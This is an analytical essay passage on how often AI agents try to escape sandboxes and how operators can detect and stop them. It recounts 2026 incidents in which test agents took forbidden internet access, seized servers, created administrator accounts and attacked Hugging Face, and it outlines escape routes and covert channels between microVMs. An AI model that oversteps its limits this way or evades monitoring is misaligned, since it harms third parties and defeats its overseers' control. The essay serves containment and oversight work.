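| Model | Tasks refused at the start | Runs with refusal-like language later on | Failed runs in which the model stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 18 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 41% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 of 17 | 38% | 67% |
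| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | Almost none | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | Almost none | 0% |

The last column is probably based on few runs, since GPT-5.2's 92% could be 12 out of 13, but the differences between models are still large. GPT-5.2's 27% success rate on the benchmark may be low partly because the model gave up, so an operator who took that rate as a measure of skill might underestimate what the model could do if it kept going.

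Refusals are not much of a barrier either. The models usually objected that they needed authorisation, but often finished the task anyway. Hostile text that claimed to give authorisation might remove the objection.

The table doesn't show how often an agent would try to escape unprompted. Opus 4.5 was following the operator's instructions, so its zeros aren't evidence that it would attack a sandbox during an ordinary task such as fixing a spreadsheet.

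### Ordinary work

For everyday tasks the evidence is more reassuring. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in AISI's test, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Socket, a software security company, complains in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out independent findings that undercut its portrayal of Astra as better behaved.

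Both results can be right, because a model can improve on the average coding task while getting worse on the rare one that leaves it no permitted way forward. Most coding tasks can be finished within bounds, so they seldom show what a model does in that situation.

Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts from its own records gives the lowest rate. It found only the four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one run in 69 million. But most of those transcripts probably involved no internet access and no reason to attack anything. Among the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged for signs of internet access, the rate is about one in 1.3 million. Both figures leave out attempts that failed or did little harm, so they can serve as a rough guide to how rare serious cases are, but not to how often agents test their restrictions.

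### An agent that behaves differently when it matters

A low rate of escape attempts in tests is evidence about later runs only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent might try to escape only when it judged that nobody was testing it and that it would probably succeed. If that situation never arose in 10,000 test runs, the agent would make no attempts, and the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on its attempt rate at 0.03%. That limit wouldn't apply to real use, where the situation could arise, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't fix the problem.

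To behave like this, an agent would need to recognise tests. Some agents can learn a lot about their surroundings. In an AISI experiment published in April, an agent inside a sandbox worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, despite countermeasures. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI lists the same problem as a limitation of its own results.

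Agents can mistake real systems for simulated ones. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Tests can also exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, and they might have been more careful with real systems. So an operator doesn't know whether the rate of harmful actions in a simulation is too high or too low an estimate of the rate on real systems.

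In the known incidents, the agents seem to have been trying to complete their tasks rather than waiting for a chance to escape. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the exercise. If future agents resemble these, better instructions and solvable tasks should remove much of the risk.

That expectation is reasonable, but it is weak support for a guarantee. Anthropic said in July that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what they said they believed. Anthropic had not seen signs of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release. Marchand and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models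 reasoned strategically about how to get around oversight when that served the objectives they had been trained on.

A sandbox meant to hold a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its operator's, has to work when the model's good behaviour fails. Anyone who counts a low rate of escape attempts as part of the sandbox's strength is still relying on that good behaviour. AISI drew this lesson from its own incident, writing that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

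### Which rate to use

A team that runs a coding agent on ordinary tasks, with the developer's safeguards on, should plan around how often the agent tries to get out on average, because treating every run as an attack would be wasteful. It should estimate that rate from tasks like its own, including some that the agent can't finish, since attempts are most likely on those. If the agent reads email or web pages written by strangers, the team should assume a higher rate, because an outsider can use that text to prompt an attempt the agent wouldn't otherwise make.

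Anyone who needs a safety guarantee should assume that the agent will make a determined attempt to get out, and so set the probability of an attempt to 1. This applies to a developer testing a new model with its safeguards off, and to anyone who claims that a sandbox would hold a misaligned model. The risk of escape then depends only on the chance that an attempt succeeds.

That chance can change abruptly from one model to the next. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, told to take over a well-protected simulated company network, succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so an operator who had relied on its failures would have been unprepared for Astra. The models' safeguards were off, no people were defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better start than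 AISI had intended. The target was also a company network, not a hypervisor.

An agent doing ordinary tasks might try to escape in one run out of a thousand. An operator who instead assumes an attempt in every run would need a sandbox where attempts succeed a thousand times less often to expect the same number of escapes.

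## What the operator can see, limit and stop

An agent's attempt to escape may fail because someone stops it in time. Companies try to stop hackers too, but an operator controls the agent itself, its machine and the software that carries out its commands. If operators used this control to stop most attempts, human attackers' success rates would overstate how often agents succeed. OpenAI had this control in July 2026, but it linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

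### What an operator can do that a company facing hackers cannot

An operator can record every command an agent gives, because the agent acts through its harness, which can save a copy of each command outside the sandbox. But a company that has been hacked usually has to reconstruct the intruder's commands from traces on its own machines.

Recording stops an attempt only if a person or program reads the record during the run. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports about 17,600 agent actions recovered from the attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need about 147 hours to review them, or nearly four working weeks.

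About three people reading around the clock could have kept up with a two-day attack, but only if they had known which actions to read. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had each taken 100 actions (an invented figure), reading them all would have taken almost 17,000 hours.

Programs therefore have to do most of the reading. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run and can block them. OpenAI tested the reviewer on some of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew those runs were dangerous, and it doesn't report a false alarm rate.

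An operator can also cap the time and tokens each run can use. In SandboxEscapeBench, agents escaped more often with larger budgets, so a lower cap would have prevented some escapes. But a low cap stops an agent from finishing long, legitimate tasks.

Starting each run in a fresh environment removes anything an earlier agent left there. After a human intrusion, defenders have to find every hidden way back in, and may miss one. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but all the agents shared a package server that lasted from run to run. On July 20, after agents had spread into its systems, OpenAI had to do the usual cleanup after a hack. It disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and began rebuilding a whole cluster of machines.

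Cutting off the network is simpler for an operator than for most companies, because most companies need the internet to do business. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants companies to be able to turn off a model's network access by hand during risky tests. She adds that stricter isolation might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug in directly.

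The strength of a network restriction depends on what enforces it. TechRadar describes a draft scheme that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A setting that the program inside can ignore scores 1, and a restriction that it can't bypass, but the operator could change, scores 2.

Finally, an operator can have the same model attack the sandbox before the real run. OpenAI has since tested its sandboxes this way, and its agents found serious flaws that the company could fix before it resumed training.

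### Crashes in SandboxEscapeBench

Operators can sometimes notice attempts to break isolation software. For example, an exploit that corrupts the wrong part of a kernel's memory may crash the machine instead of giving the attacker control.

Marchand and colleagues noticed this when they gave newer models 100 million tokens per run. They searched the failed runs for signs that the agent had broken its own sandbox, such as a long series of commands that all failed with the same error. The fourth column below is calculated from their counts and the 90 runs per model.

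| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox stopped responding | Such crashes as a share of all runs | Median point in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) | 16% | 16% of the way through |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) | 17% | 5% |

The median crash came 11% of the way through the run. This suggests that an operator who watches for crashes would get an early warning, but the percentage exaggerates how early. Agents often continued for many turns after the sandbox stopped working, which lengthened the run and made the crash appear earlier in it. Some used those turns to try to tell the researchers about the problem. The budget was also very large, at 100 million tokens. An agent that used them at a steady rate would have used 4 million after 4% of the run,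 which is more than the whole budget in the original test.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's ability to act. The crashes in their tests did stop the agent from acting, but nobody was monitoring the runs, so they could not test whether a crash would attract attention. In 18 of the 75 crashes they classified, the whole virtual machine stopped responding. In the other 57, the problem was in the container or the software that managed it. Operators often set such software to restart failed containers automatically, so they could mistake a crash for an ordinary fault.

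In the Trail of Bits test of Firecracker, the agent crashed the host without escaping. An operator who took the crash as a warning could have stopped the agent at that point.

When a sandbox is easy to escape, a crash may come too late to warn the operator. Mythos Preview escaped in 76 runs and crashed the sandbox in 14. If an operator ran it repeatedly on tasks like these and shut everything down at the first crash, an escape would come first about 84% of the time. Each task had a planted weakness. An agent would probably need many more tries to escape a well-maintained sandbox, so there should be more crashes per escape. Nobody has published that ratio for a hypervisor.

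### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a sandbox has a flaw the agent can use. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that makes the operator stop the agent for good. Most attempts do neither, so the agent tries again. With unlimited attempts, either an escape or a stop must eventually happen, and the chance that the escape comes first is

P(escape) = *s* / (*s* + *r* × *a*)

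where *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *a* is the chance that it sets off an alarm, and *r* is the share of alarms that the operator acts on. If the operator acts on every alarm, the result is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. With no alarms, repeated attempts would make escape certain. But if the operator acts on only one alarm in ten, a stop is no more likely than an escape on any attempt, and the agent gets out 50% of the time.

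The operator also has to act quickly and stop every agent that might continue the attack:

| What the operator does | Chance that an agent eventually escapes |
|---|---|
| Stops all agents at once after any alarm | 9% |
| Stops all agents after any alarm, but only after 100 more attempts | 18% |
| Stops all agents after any alarm, but only after 1,000 more attempts | 67% |
| Stops all agents at once, but acts on one alarm in ten | 50% |
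| Stops only the agent that set off the alarm, and starts another, for ten runs in all | 61% |
| Ignores every alarm | 100% |

A cap on the length of a run adds to this protection. If the operator acts on every alarm and the agent can make only 50 attempts, the chance of escape falls from 9% to about 4%.

Operators may ignore alarms if most of them are false. Suppose one run in a thousand includes a real attempt to escape, and a monitoring program catches every attempt but also wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. Operators would then see about ten false alarms for every real one. After a few weeks, they might reasonably assume that the next alarm was false too. A monitor that raises fewer false alarms could therefore prevent more escapes, even if it missed some real attempts.

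### OpenAI's alarms in 2026

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before it shut down the tests:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not connect this with the later problems | Took administrator control of the package server on June 26 |
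| June 27 | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | Traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue | Kept using the server until it failed on July 4 |
| July 5 | The server was down and showed signs of a takeover | Took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on July 7 | Reached the internet early on July 8 and attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool detected unusual use of access rights linked to the server | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later | Took over a host machine before the stop |

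Staff may have let the test continue on June 27 because scanning a network is normal for an agent asked to hack something. If so, alarms are hardest to interpret in hacking tests, where the operator most needs them.

In July, the people in charge of the response also lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to them, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. They treated the July 5 outage as a security problem in one server, although the agents were also coordinating with one another and would look for another way out.

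The response on July 5 stopped the tests only temporarily. Restarting them gave the agents new attempts, as in the example where the operator replaces each agent it stops. Only one of the three alarms from June 27 onward led OpenAI to shut the tests down for good. If the operator in the example acted on one alarm in three, the 9% chance would rise to 23%. Three alarms are too few to estimate OpenAI's true rate, but they show that an operator can't assume every alarm will lead to a lasting stop.

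The delay in responding on July 19 gave agents time to gain more access. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had begun to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They escaped from a container to its host at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, and responders began stopping the tests three minutes later. OpenAI has since set a one-hour limit for staff to be notified and respond. Under that limit, a response would have been due by about 13:03, before the agents did any of this.

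Hugging Face's experience is probably the best evidence against the view that operators are better placed than companies facing hackers. To Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were ordinary outside attackers, and it had no control over them or access to their reasoning or instructions. Yet OpenAI acknowledged in July that Hugging Face's security team and Hugging Face's own agents had detected and stopped the activity on their systems. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about whether its data was safe, and found evidence that OpenAI's agents were involved on July 20.

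Hugging Face did not prevent the intrusion, so its defence fell short too. But the incident shows that an operator can control the agents and still fail to stop them in time. OpenAI's security tools did raise alarms about the testing environment, but its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research workloads. During these tests, OpenAI therefore made little use of its access to that reasoning, which Hugging Face could never have had.

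Once OpenAI understood what had happened, its control over the model helped. It blocked the test from running, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. A company attacked by human hackers cannot shut them down this way. Even so, stopping the model took time. OpenAI believed on July 23 that it had shut down every version, but found another and stopped it on July 29.

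### What OpenAI changed, and what happened next

OpenAI's new design assumes that agents may take over any one sandbox, service or machine. Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the design should have started from this assumption, since designers of web browsers and other modern sandboxes have long assumed that attackers will eventually get through.

OpenAI first required its research sandboxes to use microVMs and blocked all their outbound network access. Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, said microVMs would make escape substantially harder but not impossible, according to the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI later allowed a short list of approved connections and added separate network controls around each sandbox and around the whole cluster. It also said it was installing more sensors and tripwires, and developing tools to stop every test of a given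 type at once. Another planned system will end a test automatically if staff don't respond to an alert.

Two separate layers can greatly reduce the risk. If each has a 10% chance of having a gap, and the gaps are independent, the chance that both have one is 1%. The reduction is smaller if one mistake can create a gap in both.

OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks in August. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and expand monitoring. An agent got out again on September 20. Its task was to identify the author of a blog post, and its search tool had returned nothing useful. It found that a misconfigured service for looking up internet addresses would pass its messages to the outside world. The agent used the service to send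 at least 20 questions to a public chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour in under 15 minutes. Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* reports that a reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. But the training run did not stop automatically as planned, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

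Detection had improved since July, when agents were on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. But stopping the agent still took far longer than the company's one-hour limit. Noticing an escape within minutes does little good if the agent can keep working for hours. This agent chose actions that did little harm, but OpenAI's slow response would have allowed much worse.

After this incident, OpenAI paused training that used tools for its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of the strengthened environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on October 1.

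These tests are the best evidence so far that rehearsing with AI agents can make a sandbox safer. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the findings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026) says some tests began with an agent in full control of its host, as if the inner defences had already failed, to see whether it could still reach the internet. An operator can learn from such tests whether the outer layers would hold, even if no agent has yet broken through the inner ones.

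Agents in separate microVMs also exchanged information through the processor they shared. OpenAI had usually told them which channel to try or how to use it, and most of the channels were slow. Even so, two microVMs on one machine are not completely isolated from each other, so an operator who needs to keep agents from communicating may have to put them on different machines.

The same tests also show the danger of relying on rehearsal. Attack testing in August had left the September gap open, and the next round of tests found ways out of virtual machines that OpenAI had already hardened. Each round lowered the risk, but since every round found flaws, there are probably more. Rehearsals also have to be repeated with each stronger model.

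OpenAI now keeps its most advanced training off the live internet, and agents practise browsing in an "offline world" of stored web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards justify wider access. The separation is not complete, because staff need some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments, and an agent might one day find one.

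Independent evidence about these defences is limited. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The claim that the new containment works is based mainly on OpenAI's own tests.

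OpenAI does not claim that the new sandboxes are enough. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the July incident showed why the company "should not rely on sandboxing alone". OpenAI now monitors every internal use of its models that involves tools, and its strongest models regularly try to break out of the training environment.

An operator that wants to rely on stopping escape attempts should measure how often it can. One way is to stage harmless attempts without warning the staff on duty, and record how many they stop before the agent would have got out. If they stopped all of 30 staged attempts, the failure rate could still be as high as 10% by the 3/*n* rule. That would justify lowering an estimated escape rate tenfold, if real attempts were no harder to notice or stop than the staged ones.
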